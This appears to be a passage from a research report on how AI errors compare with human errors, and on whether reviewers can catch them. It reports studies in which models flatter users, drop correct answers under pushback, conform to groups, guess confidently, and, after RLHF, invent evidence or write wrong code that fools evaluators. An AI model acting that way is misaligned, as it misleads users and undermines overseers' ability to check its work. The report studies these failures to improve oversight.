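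## Agreement with the user and with the group

Sycophancy ties a model's errors to the reviewer's more directly than anchoring or framing does, because a model that agrees with its user repeats whatever mistake that user makes, while anchoring leads it to a mistake that many people would make. Conformity can also tie models' errors together when several models check one another's work.

### A review that adds no evidence

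Suppose a payments program sometimes overcharges customers because of a rounding error, but the engineer looking for the fault suspects the currency conversion. They tell a model, "I think the conversion code is wrong. Do you agree?" The model agrees and lists some weaknesses in that code, and the engineer takes this as a second opinion that confirms their own.

How much the model's agreement is worth depends on how often it would also have agreed with a wrong hunch:

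odds that the hunch is right after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if right ÷ chance of agreement if wrong)

Suppose an engineer's hunches about code are right 60 per cent of the time. A model that judged the code independently might agree with 90 per cent of the right hunches and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Its agreement would raise the probability that a hunch is right from 60 to about 87 per cent. If a model instead agrees with 95 per cent of hunches whether they are right or wrong, its agreement leaves the probability at 60 per cent. An engineer who mistakes the second model for the first will become more confident without good reason, and the records will show a second review even though the model's agreement added no evidence.

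A less extreme model might agree with 95 per cent of right hunches and 80 per cent of wrong ones. Its agreement raises the probability that a hunch is right to only 64 per cent. Its objections are rare but worth attention, because a hunch it objects to has only a 27 per cent chance of being right.

### How training rewards agreement

Sycophancy is usually attributed to the people who rate a model's answers during training. Raters tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe. This does no harm when the rater is right, but when the rater is wrong, the correct answer looks like a mistake. The reward model, which predicts ratings, therefore learns to score agreement highly. Training on those scores then makes the language model agree more often, even when the user is wrong.

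In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used a set of human ratings from Anthropic to test whether people prefer answers that agree with the user. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. But no feature changed the chance that people preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

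Training can magnify even a six-point preference. Reward models usually score answers so that the chance that people prefer one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If people prefer the agreeing answer 56 per cent of the time, the difference is ln(56 ÷ 44), or 0.24. In the formula from Christian and colleagues, β sets how much the ratings count. By this formula, a model that agrees half the time before training will agree 56 per cent of the time afterwards if β is 1, and 92 per cent if β is 10.

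Agreeing with a mistaken user can also lower a model's ratings, since raters often notice that the answer is untrue. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also generated many answers to each question and used the reward model to select the best. The selected answers were less truthful than those selected when the reward model's prompt included an explicit request from the user for the truth.

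*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) checked three sets of human ratings with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. On average, people preferred somewhat more validating answers, but ties were common, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Raters therefore reward flattery only in some subjects and under some rating instructions, which makes it harder for a developer to find and remove.

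### The first measurements

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues tested for sycophancy using questions on politics, philosophy and AI research that language models had written. In each prompt, a user stated an opinion, and the researchers checked whether the model's answer matched it. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026), large models already agreed with the user after pretraining, and training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. A later rerun of the AI research questions on OpenAI's base models found little or no sycophancy, so the origin of the behaviour was disputed from the start.

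Agreeing with an opinion is not clearly an error, so *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) used false statements about sums. All but the smallest model rejected these statements nearly 100 per cent of the time. When the user endorsed a statement, however, all the models tended to switch and accept it.

Sharma and colleagues tested five chat assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on tasks closer to ordinary use. The assistants praised an argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it, and less when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake, although they could name the right poet when asked. Accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent when a user suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. When the researchers responded to correct answers with "I don't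 think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

Those assistants are long out of date. Yao and colleagues report that across several studies, such objections made chat models drop a correct answer on 10 to 80 per cent of items, depending on the model and the wording.

### Wrong answers that raters accept

Sycophancy is one way for a model to earn approval without being right. Another is to make a wrong answer more convincing to everyone. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found this effect in two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, evaluators had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

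| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval after training | Wrong judgements by evaluators, before | Wrong judgements by evaluators, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general human preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, human judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training on general preferences, evaluators accepted 46.7 per cent of its answers before training and 70.2 per cent afterwards. Their catch rate, the share of wrong answers they recognised as wrong, thus fell from 53 to 30 per cent.

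The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. The trained model cherry-picked or made up supporting evidence, and its arguments contained subtle errors of cause and effect. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for, and its wrong programs passed the evaluators' tests more often. This fits the argument that training removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the rest. But the models had only 7 billion parameters, the evaluators worked under time pressure, and the reward in the programming task was based on simulated human checking, not human ratings.

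A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Willison (2025), in *30th April 2025*, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

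A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the new reward from the effects of the other changes.

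The failure to catch the problem is better documented. OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well. A trial that measures what users like was unlikely to reveal that the model had learned to please them. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would hold back a model over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

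### Taking the user's side

When people ask whether they behaved well, a model can flatter them without saying anything false, because such questions, unlike questions of fact, often have no answer that someone can look up. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy and measure it by comparing models' answers with people's answers to the same requests.

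They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and counted the share of clear verdicts that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed the user 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher, at about 87 per cent. The paper describes such gaps as percentages by which models endorsed users "more often", but they are differences in percentage points, as Jason Lee (2026) points out in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*.

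Cheng and colleagues explain in the study's 2025 preprint that the human answers came from professional advice columnists and top-voted Reddit replies. Strangers on Reddit may be blunter than a friend, so some of the gap may reflect who was answering.

The researchers also chose 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. In one case described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". The human rate on these posts is zero because of how the researchers selected them, but a model that sides with the writer half the time is still a poor source of criticism. The models tested are from the GPT-4o generation,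 so the rates may not hold for the models of late 2026.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how such answers affect a user's judgement. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up to either endorse or disapprove of their actions. Those who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. In the other two, people read a single reply about an imagined conflict, and the effects were larger. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 per cent of those who had read an endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others.

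Participants also rated the endorsing answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Some described the model as "objective" or "fair". Using these ratings in the next round of training would reward the answers that had misled participants. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not make it less persuasive.

None of these experiments had a neutral model for comparison, so they can't show how much of the difference came from endorsement and how much from criticism. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Jason Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart that partly fills this gap. In it, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the default model about as much as the agreeing one and put about as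 little thought into their replies. They wrote longer and more developed replies to the challenging chatbot and felt they had learned more from it, but they liked it less. The experiment did not measure whether the default model made people more certain of being right.

### Yielding to a group of models

Developers increasingly have several models work together or vote on an answer, but when a model copies the majority, its vote adds no evidence that the answer is correct.

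*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapted Asch's conformity test for 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again in a fresh session, this time with seven other participants all giving the same scripted wrong answer. The questions ranged from comparing lines drawn in text to school science and logic puzzles. In some versions, the researchers labeled the other participants as members of the model's own group or a different one. The human figures below come from Asch's 1951 study and a 1990 study by Abrams and colleagues.

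| What the others do | People who give the wrong answer | Models that give the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All give the same wrong answer | about 32% | 13.3% |
| The same, from the participant's own group | 58% | 16.7% |
| The same, from a different group | 8% | 7.6% |
| One of them gives the right answer | about 5.5% | little change on average |

Asking the models to reason before answering halved the rate at which they yielded, from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent. Both models and people vary widely around the average. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the smallest models, yielded 40.8 per cent of the time, while no other model yielded more than 16.9 per cent of the time. In Asch's study, 30 per cent of participants gave the wrong answer on at least half of the rigged questions, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026).

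Asch's participants could plainly see the right answer, but the models yielded most on the kinds of question they found hardest. A low average rate of yielding is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because people are most likely to want a second opinion on hard questions. A single correct participant didn't reliably help. When one human gave the right answer against a wrong majority of AI participants, models sided with the majority more often than when no human spoke. A human reviewer whose comment is one among several could face the same problem.

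The newest models also conform to a group, at least where more than one answer is plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini families on ten sentences with a missing word. They first had each model fill in the blank 100 times to see which words it used most often. They then gave the model a choice of words, with or without a list of other participants who had all picked the word it had used less often.

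A group of ten other participants made the models 49 percentage points more likely to pick the group's word when it was one the models sometimes wrote unprompted. The shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It was 30 points when the models had never written the word but it was close in meaning to their favourite, and zero when the word changed the sense of the sentence. Several words fitted each blank, so following the group was often not a mistake. But the pattern is bad for oversight, because the models followed the group more when its answer was plausible, and a human reviewer is likely to miss a plausible wrong answer.

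It is doubtful whether any of this is social. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) showed six small models their own correct answer, followed by six lines asserting a wrong one, and asked again. With no speaker named, the models switched to a wrong answer in 66.5 per cent of cases. The rate fell to 57.4 per cent when each line was attributed to a numbered "person" and rose to 79.4 per cent when the lines were attributed to a panel of expert professors. When the models were simply asked to double-check, the rate was only 10.3 per cent. Most of the effect therefore comes from repeating an answer, regardless of who is said to have given it.

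These rates are several times as high as those Soffer and colleagues found. The choice of models can't explain the difference, since both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and neither model yielded more than 16.9 per cent of the time in the Soffer study. Conformity rates evidently depend heavily on how the prompt presents the other answers, so the finding that models conform less than people holds for one set-up rather than in general.

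The same weakness could affect models that act as reviewers. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) examines panels of models that judge whether content is safe, and warns that model judges share blind spots even before they see one another's verdicts. If a prompt also shows every judge the same misleading opinion, a unanimous verdict may be little more reliable than a single judge's.

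### Inherited bias or product of the reward?

People flatter and go along with groups, and they have written about both at length, so a model could have learned to agree from its training text. But this does not easily explain why models endorsed the user 87 per cent of the time in the study by Cheng and colleagues. If they simply copied how people answer requests for advice, they would do so about 39 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues take the other common view, that sycophancy emerges from training on human feedback. In that case, the human bias is the rater's preference for agreement, and the model has learned to satisfy that preference without having it.

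Yao and colleagues found evidence for both origins by following 13 saved versions of open models from pretraining to release. They began with a problem of measurement. Whether a suggestion changes a model's answer depends on how strongly it pushes the model and on how firmly the model held the answer before:

lead = log(probability of the model's own answer) − log(probability of the suggested answer)

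push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original answer's lead. Suppose the original answer leads by 1 in a base model and by 3 in its chat version, and "I think the answer is B" pushes both models toward B by 2. Only the base model switches, although the suggestion influenced both equally. Someone who counted only changed answers would wrongly conclude that chat training had made the model less open to influence.

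By this measure, every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim influenced it more than an unreliable person's. The sources had the same order of influence in the chat versions. This deference comes from pretraining, and some of it is reasonable, since professors are right more often.

By contrast, base models mostly kept their answers when a user said an answer didn't seem right but gave no reason or alternative. Every version with later training dropped its answer more often than its base model did, regardless of how firmly it had held that answer. This included versions trained only on example answers, before any training on ranked answers, which is further evidence that a reward for pleasing raters isn't the whole explanation. The finding that base models keep their answers is disputed, however. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Genadi and colleagues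 in which base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged.

The reward explanation fits conformity to other models less well. Soffer and colleagues point out that raters reward a model for pleasing the person it is answering, while another model in the conversation gives no reward. Training to please people also doesn't explain why the models trusted a group less when it was labeled "Green" instead of "Blue". Soffer and colleagues think the most likely source is human writing, which is full of people trusting their own group and doubting outsiders.

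The most troubling result for a reviewer is that most of the chat models Yao and colleagues tested gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones when an objection named an alternative answer. If the model had first told the engineer with the payments program that the rounding was at fault, and then changed its answer when the engineer replied that it was surely the conversion, the change would have been little evidence of where the fault was.

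## Whether people can predict where a model will fail

Schneier and Sanders expect people to foresee a model's mistakes more easily when the mistakes resemble human ones. A fair test is to take a theory that already predicts people's mistakes, apply it to new problems, and see whether models make the predicted errors.

### Predicting errors from a theory of human reasoning

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, ran such a test with the erotetic theory of reasoning, which treats reasoning as a search for answers to questions. One of the theory's standard examples has two premises:

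1. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
2. Sally has a king.

It does not follow that Mary has an ace, because both premises are also true if John has a queen, Peter has a jack, Sally has a king and nobody has an ace. In an earlier study, 60 per cent of people thought it did follow.

According to the theory, people treat the two possibilities as rival answers to a question. Sally's king matches the first possibility, so they keep that one and drop the other too early. They could correct this mistake by asking what would follow if the second possibility were true, but many don't.

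Richardson and colleagues used a program that implements the theory to generate 383 problems on which it predicts people will commit a fallacy, and gave them to 38 models, the newest from early 2025. They set the problems in invented worlds so that the models could not recognise them from textbooks. In one, an alchemist knows that either a dust can transmute and a mercury can bend time, or the dust grants immortality and the mercury affects spirits. The alchemist also knows that the dust grants immortality. It does not follow that the mercury affects spirits, because the dust could have both properties, in which case the first possibility may be the true one. The predicted fallacy is to conclude that the mercury does affect spirits. The researchers asked the models what, if anything, followed, and warned them that the answer might be nothing.

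For each model, the researchers calculated

fallacy share = wrong answers that match a predicted fallacy ÷ all wrong answers

Models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, tended to have higher fallacy shares, with a rank correlation of 0.36, but they were no more accurate on these problems. Accuracy averaged 41 per cent across models and ranged from 19 to 92 per cent.

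Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so a model's place in the ratings accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in its place on fallacy share. The correlation is evidence of a trend across many models, but it is a poor guide to any one of them. The researchers found no significant link between a model's rating and the total number of predicted fallacies it produced, so the correlation doesn't show that stronger models commit more fallacies. Its cause hasn't been established, but Richardson and colleagues suggest that stronger models may learn from more examples of flawed human reasoning, or that training on human feedback may make models reason alike.

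Even a high fallacy share would give a reviewer only limited help. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems wrong, and half of its wrong answers are predicted fallacies. Someone who knew the theory could describe those 30 wrong answers in advance, but not say which problems they would occur on. The theory would not predict the other 30. The researchers also kept only problems designed to lead people into a fallacy, so the result may not hold for a model's errors in general.

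The second finding is stronger evidence that models resemble people. People often avoid these fallacies when they read the premises in the opposite order. According to the theory, this is because someone who reads about Sally's king before the two possibilities has nothing to discard yet. When Richardson and colleagues reversed the premises, between 20 and 88 per cent of a model's fallacies became correct answers, and the effect was statistically significant in 27 of the 38 models. These percentages may be somewhat too high, because some answers might have changed on a second attempt anyway. But the same change helps both models and people, and a reviewer can easily use it as a check by stating the facts in a different order and seeing whether the model's conclusion changes.

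### What people infer from one answer

People who use a model mostly judge it by the answers they have already seen, rather than by a theory of fallacies, which few of them know. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people doing this. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it answered a different question, then revised the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law to simple logic.

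For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict them fairly well from the text of the two questions. A wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change people's minds. If a model failed a basic question about colour, for example, people would probably doubt that it could answer a complex one about chemistry.

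Inferring one ability from another is sensible with people, since someone who can do economics can usually add, but it is less safe with models. Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, correctly worked out how much of an extra dollar people would spend. This led participants to expect that it could do plain arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of which position each player held in one story about a football team, then failed on a story with almost the same wording.

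Vafa and colleagues show that a stronger model can do worse in practice for this reason. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed list of questions, but users choose what to ask:

performance in use = sum over all questions of (share of use that goes to the question × 1 if the model answers it correctly, 0 if not)

Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question. But if users realize that the first model can do only arithmetic, they will give it nothing else, and it will always be right. If they see the second model handle multivariable calculus, they will probably trust it with all three subjects. If they use it equally for each, it will be wrong a third of the time.

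To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them by how well people's expectations matched their answers:

score for one question = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will answer correctly, and α is how much a wrong answer counts relative to a right one. The researchers then rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. With α at 1, which suits someone who uses a model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. With α at 99, which suits someone who wants to be 99 per cent sure of an answer, it had the worst score, 0.379.

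The figures do show a reversal, but it is very small, and the best score at that setting was only 0.392. It also depends on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and on a program's predictions of people's beliefs rather than on beliefs about these particular models. The low scores across all eight models are more informative, because they show that people had little idea where any of these models would go wrong after seeing one answer. With α at 99, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so a score of 0.38 or 0.39 means that people would have given the model roughly a 60 per cent chance of correctly answering the questions it failed.

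### Errors on tasks that people find easy

A user who has seen none of a model's answers might guess that it will fail where people struggle. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this guess in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, using 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families released between 2020 and 2023. The test items were sums, anagrams, questions about geography and science, and tasks such as reordering a list. They scored each item from 0 to 100 by the percentage of people participants would expect to get it wrong. For example, 24,427 + 7,120 scored about 35, and a sum of two very long numbers scored 99.

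In almost every model family and task, accuracy fell as questions got harder for people. But errors never became rare enough to ignore at any level of difficulty, except for GPT-4 on easier science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60 per cent accuracy even on the easiest questions. People could therefore expect more errors on hard questions, but they couldn't safely stop checking the easy ones.

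In a second study, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether the models' answers were correct. Easy sums and a wider range of anagrams were the only questions on which participants accepted so few wrong answers that the models' errors would do little harm. Anyone can verify these answers by adding the digits or matching the letters. Participants also often accepted wrong answers to questions they recognised as hard. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might do better in their own fields.

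These models are now old, and the study left out models that reason at length or use tools. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures in newer models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these examples can't show how common the failures are.

The best evidence for current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test with 544 questions that most people can answer easily. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. The questions come in families of four, with an original and three close variants.

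The five best of 18 models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single attempt, and with four attempts they always got at least one answer right. Kelly and colleagues then counted a family of question variants as passed only if the model answered all the variants correctly and consistently across repeated attempts. By that standard the five models averaged 85.8 per cent. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes the highest score, 92.4 per cent, to GPT-6.2 Astra. The lowest published score was 18.6 per cent.

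Models are thus much more reliable on easy questions than they were in 2023, at least the best ones. The remaining failures make it harder to judge a model by trying it out, because a model that answers a question correctly once may still fail on the same question or a near copy. However, the researchers chose original questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four attempts, so the exam overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. They also required that a failure would look absurd, which deliberately selects the errors that people are least likely to expect.

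Even so, the errors had a pattern. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. This is a good reason to check a model's reading of a chart more carefully than its summary of a letter, though a reviewer still wouldn't know which chart the model had misread.

People's own sense of difficulty also remains a partial guide to where current models fail. *FlowBench* (2026) asks people and models how objects in a scene are arranged after a movement. People answered 87.2 per cent of questions correctly when they had to compare positions, such as which of two objects is closer to a third, but only 71.3 per cent when they had to judge whether objects were within a certain distance. GPT-6 Astra also did worse on the second kind, but its accuracy fell by about 9 points, from 94.2 to 85.6 per cent, compared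 with about 16 points for people. Someone who relied on their own experience would have correctly predicted that the model would do worse on the second kind, but would have overestimated the drop. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is approximate.

Knowing where one model fails may not help people predict where another will. *HumanSightBench* (2026) compares models on 21 visual abilities. GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of them, but did worse than Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception. A team that switched from one of these models to the other would have to learn again where to check its work.

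### Whether a model admits that it doesn't know

Nobody needs to predict an error if the model gives a warning instead, as people often do. Zhou and colleagues measured how often models failed to do this:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions the model avoided)

The early GPT-3 models often produced text that was not an answer. By GPT-4 this had almost stopped, but plausible wrong answers had replaced many of these non-answers. Models also mostly did not decline to answer more often as questions got harder. Zhou and colleagues think that developers contributed to this by training models to sound helpful and penalising hedged answers.

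Models released in late 2026 differ widely in this ratio, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis calls the "hallucination rate". Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59 per cent of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly, although it answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from October, gives rates of 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. The models ran at different effort settings, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

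The difference matters a great deal to a reviewer. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If the first guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the other 40, it gives about 24 wrong answers, or about 28 per cent of all its answers. If the second does so on 4 per cent, it gives one or two, or fewer than 3 per cent. By declining to answer the rest, the second model also identifies nearly all the questions that someone needs to look up.

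A low guessing rate doesn't make a model better informed, and someone choosing between models by overall rank could easily miss how often each one guesses. In its main index, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on this test twice the weight of not guessing, so a developer could gain more in the ranking by adding knowledge than by improving equally at admitting ignorance.

### Teaching people a model's weak points

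If people don't predict a model's failures well on their own, teaching might help. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examines why an earlier attempt by Mozannar and colleagues failed. In that attempt, a program looked for patterns in a model's errors, the researchers taught the patterns to users, and the users answered exam questions with the model's help. Their accuracy didn't improve.

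One possible reason was that the errors had no pattern worth teaching. Stringham and colleagues defined two measures to check this:

coverage = the model's wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ all its wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit the pattern

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 exam questions wrong. Ninety of the questions are about probability, and it gets 40 of those wrong and 50 right. The pattern "probability questions" has a coverage of 20 per cent (40 of the 200 errors) and an error ratio of 0.8 (40 wrong to 50 right), so it describes a fair share of the errors and people can use it to judge when to be careful. A vaguer pattern, "questions that need several steps", might fit 150 of the wrong answers and 600 of the right ones. Its coverage is 75 per cent, but its error ratio is only 0.25, the same as for the whole exam, so it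 would not help people predict which questions the model will get wrong.

The researchers treated a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning at least one wrong answer in three. They looked for such patterns in 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each one required, and left out one skill with no correct answers. GPT-3.5-turbo had five skills that met the standard, and these accounted for 37.6 per cent of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2 per cent of its errors.

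Teachable patterns existed, but the stronger model had fewer of them, and nearly nine tenths of its errors fell outside them. A lower threshold would capture more errors but would also warn people about problems the model usually gets right. Two models are too few to show a trend, but one would expect this difference if developers find and fix the concentrated weaknesses first.

Another possible reason for the earlier failure is that the program described the patterns badly. Stringham and colleagues had a model grade the descriptions from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the known patterns, and the earlier method scored 3.25 at best. Simply giving GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better.

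Stringham and colleagues also questioned the earlier measure of success. A person may correctly decide not to trust the model on a chemistry question and still answer it wrong because they don't know chemistry. The researchers therefore tested whether people could predict when the model would fail. Twenty participants decided whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions. They then learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses from the earlier study's descriptions and repeated the task with the same questions.

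Eighteen of the 20 predicted better the second time, and the average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations, which is large. Results varied widely by subject, however:

| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before teaching | Correct predictions after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

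Where people got worse, they seem to have applied a description to questions it didn't fit. Any published list of a model's weaknesses carries this serious risk, because the list helps only if users recognise which entry applies. Each of these figures comes from few answers, so the exact sizes mean little.

The study is encouraging but limited. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited after many crowdworkers had misunderstood the task or not taken it seriously. No group answered the questions twice without teaching, so some of the improvement may have come from answering them a second time. The model was GPT-3.5-turbo, which had large and obvious weaknesses. The patterns that helped were mostly school subjects, and participants could use them without knowing whether the model's errors within those subjects resembled human ones. People may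 therefore be able to learn where a model fails even if its errors do not resemble theirs.

### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

A list of weak subjects can't help with an error that disappears when someone asks the same question again. To find out how much of a model's error is of this kind, Hägele and colleagues put each question to a model at least 30 times, split the error into squared bias and variance (the noise in Kahneman's formula), and calculated

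error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

For several questions, they added up the variances and divided by the sum of the errors. They calculated this ratio in three ways and got similar results. The easiest to follow gives each option two numbers. The first is 1 if the model picks the option and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if not. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the two numbers. A right answer has an error of 0. A wrong answer has an error of 2, with 1 from the wrong option the model picked and 1 from the right option it didn't.

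Suppose the right answer is A, and a model picks A 70 per cent of the time and B, C and D 10 per cent each. Its average error is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6. Its bias, the squared distance between its average choice and the right answer, is (1 − 0.7)² + 3 × 0.1², or 0.12. The remaining 0.48 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.48 / 0.6, or 0.8. A model that picked B every time would have an error of 2, all of it bias, and an error-incoherence of 0. A reviewer could learn to expect B from the second model, but could learn only that the first is wrong three times in ten, not when it will be wrong or which wrong answer it will pick.

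Incoherence rises with longer reasoning, but this could be because models reason for longer on harder questions. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than usual for that question and those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much more incoherent. Unusually long reasoning therefore suggests that another attempt might give a different answer. They also varied the example questions in some of the prompts, so part of the variance comes from changes in the prompt as well as chance. They tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini.

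Errors that look random in one model can follow a pattern across many models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles into eleven causes, such as missing a decisive clue or misidentifying a person. On puzzles that at least five models failed, a median of 80 per cent of the failing models did so for the same reason. Some agreement is unsurprising, because there are only eleven causes and a puzzle that depends on one small clue mostly leads to one kind of failure. But the result suggests that testers could warn users about a type of picture before anyone had tried a new model on it.

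A reviewer who can't foresee a scattered error may still expose it by asking the same question again. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Repetition therefore works best on scattered errors, which are the hardest to foresee. It helps much less when a model takes actions, such as making a payment, because people usually can't undo them to see whether the model would make the same choice again.

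## Whether people and models make the same mistakes

A reviewer who can't foresee a model's mistake may still catch it by working out the answer separately and noticing that the two answers differ. This works only on items the reviewer gets right, so the number of errors caught depends on how much the reviewer's mistakes overlap with the model's.

### How overlap lowers the catch rate

Suppose a model is wrong on a share e₁ of items, and a reviewer working alone is wrong on a share e₂. With independent errors, both would be wrong on e₁ × e₂ of the items. Error correlation adds a second term:

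chance that both are wrong = e₁ × e₂ + φ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Here φ is the correlation between human and model errors across items. It is 0 if the errors are independent and positive if they fall on the same items more often than chance.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026) compares human and model judgements on safety tasks. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65.3 per cent of the items correctly, while committees of three people, voting without help from a model, answered 62.5 per cent correctly. The committees were right and the model was wrong on 12.7 per cent of the items.

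The model was wrong on 34.7 per cent of items and people were wrong on 37.5 per cent. Both were wrong on 22 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 13 per cent (0.347 × 0.375). The correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.39.

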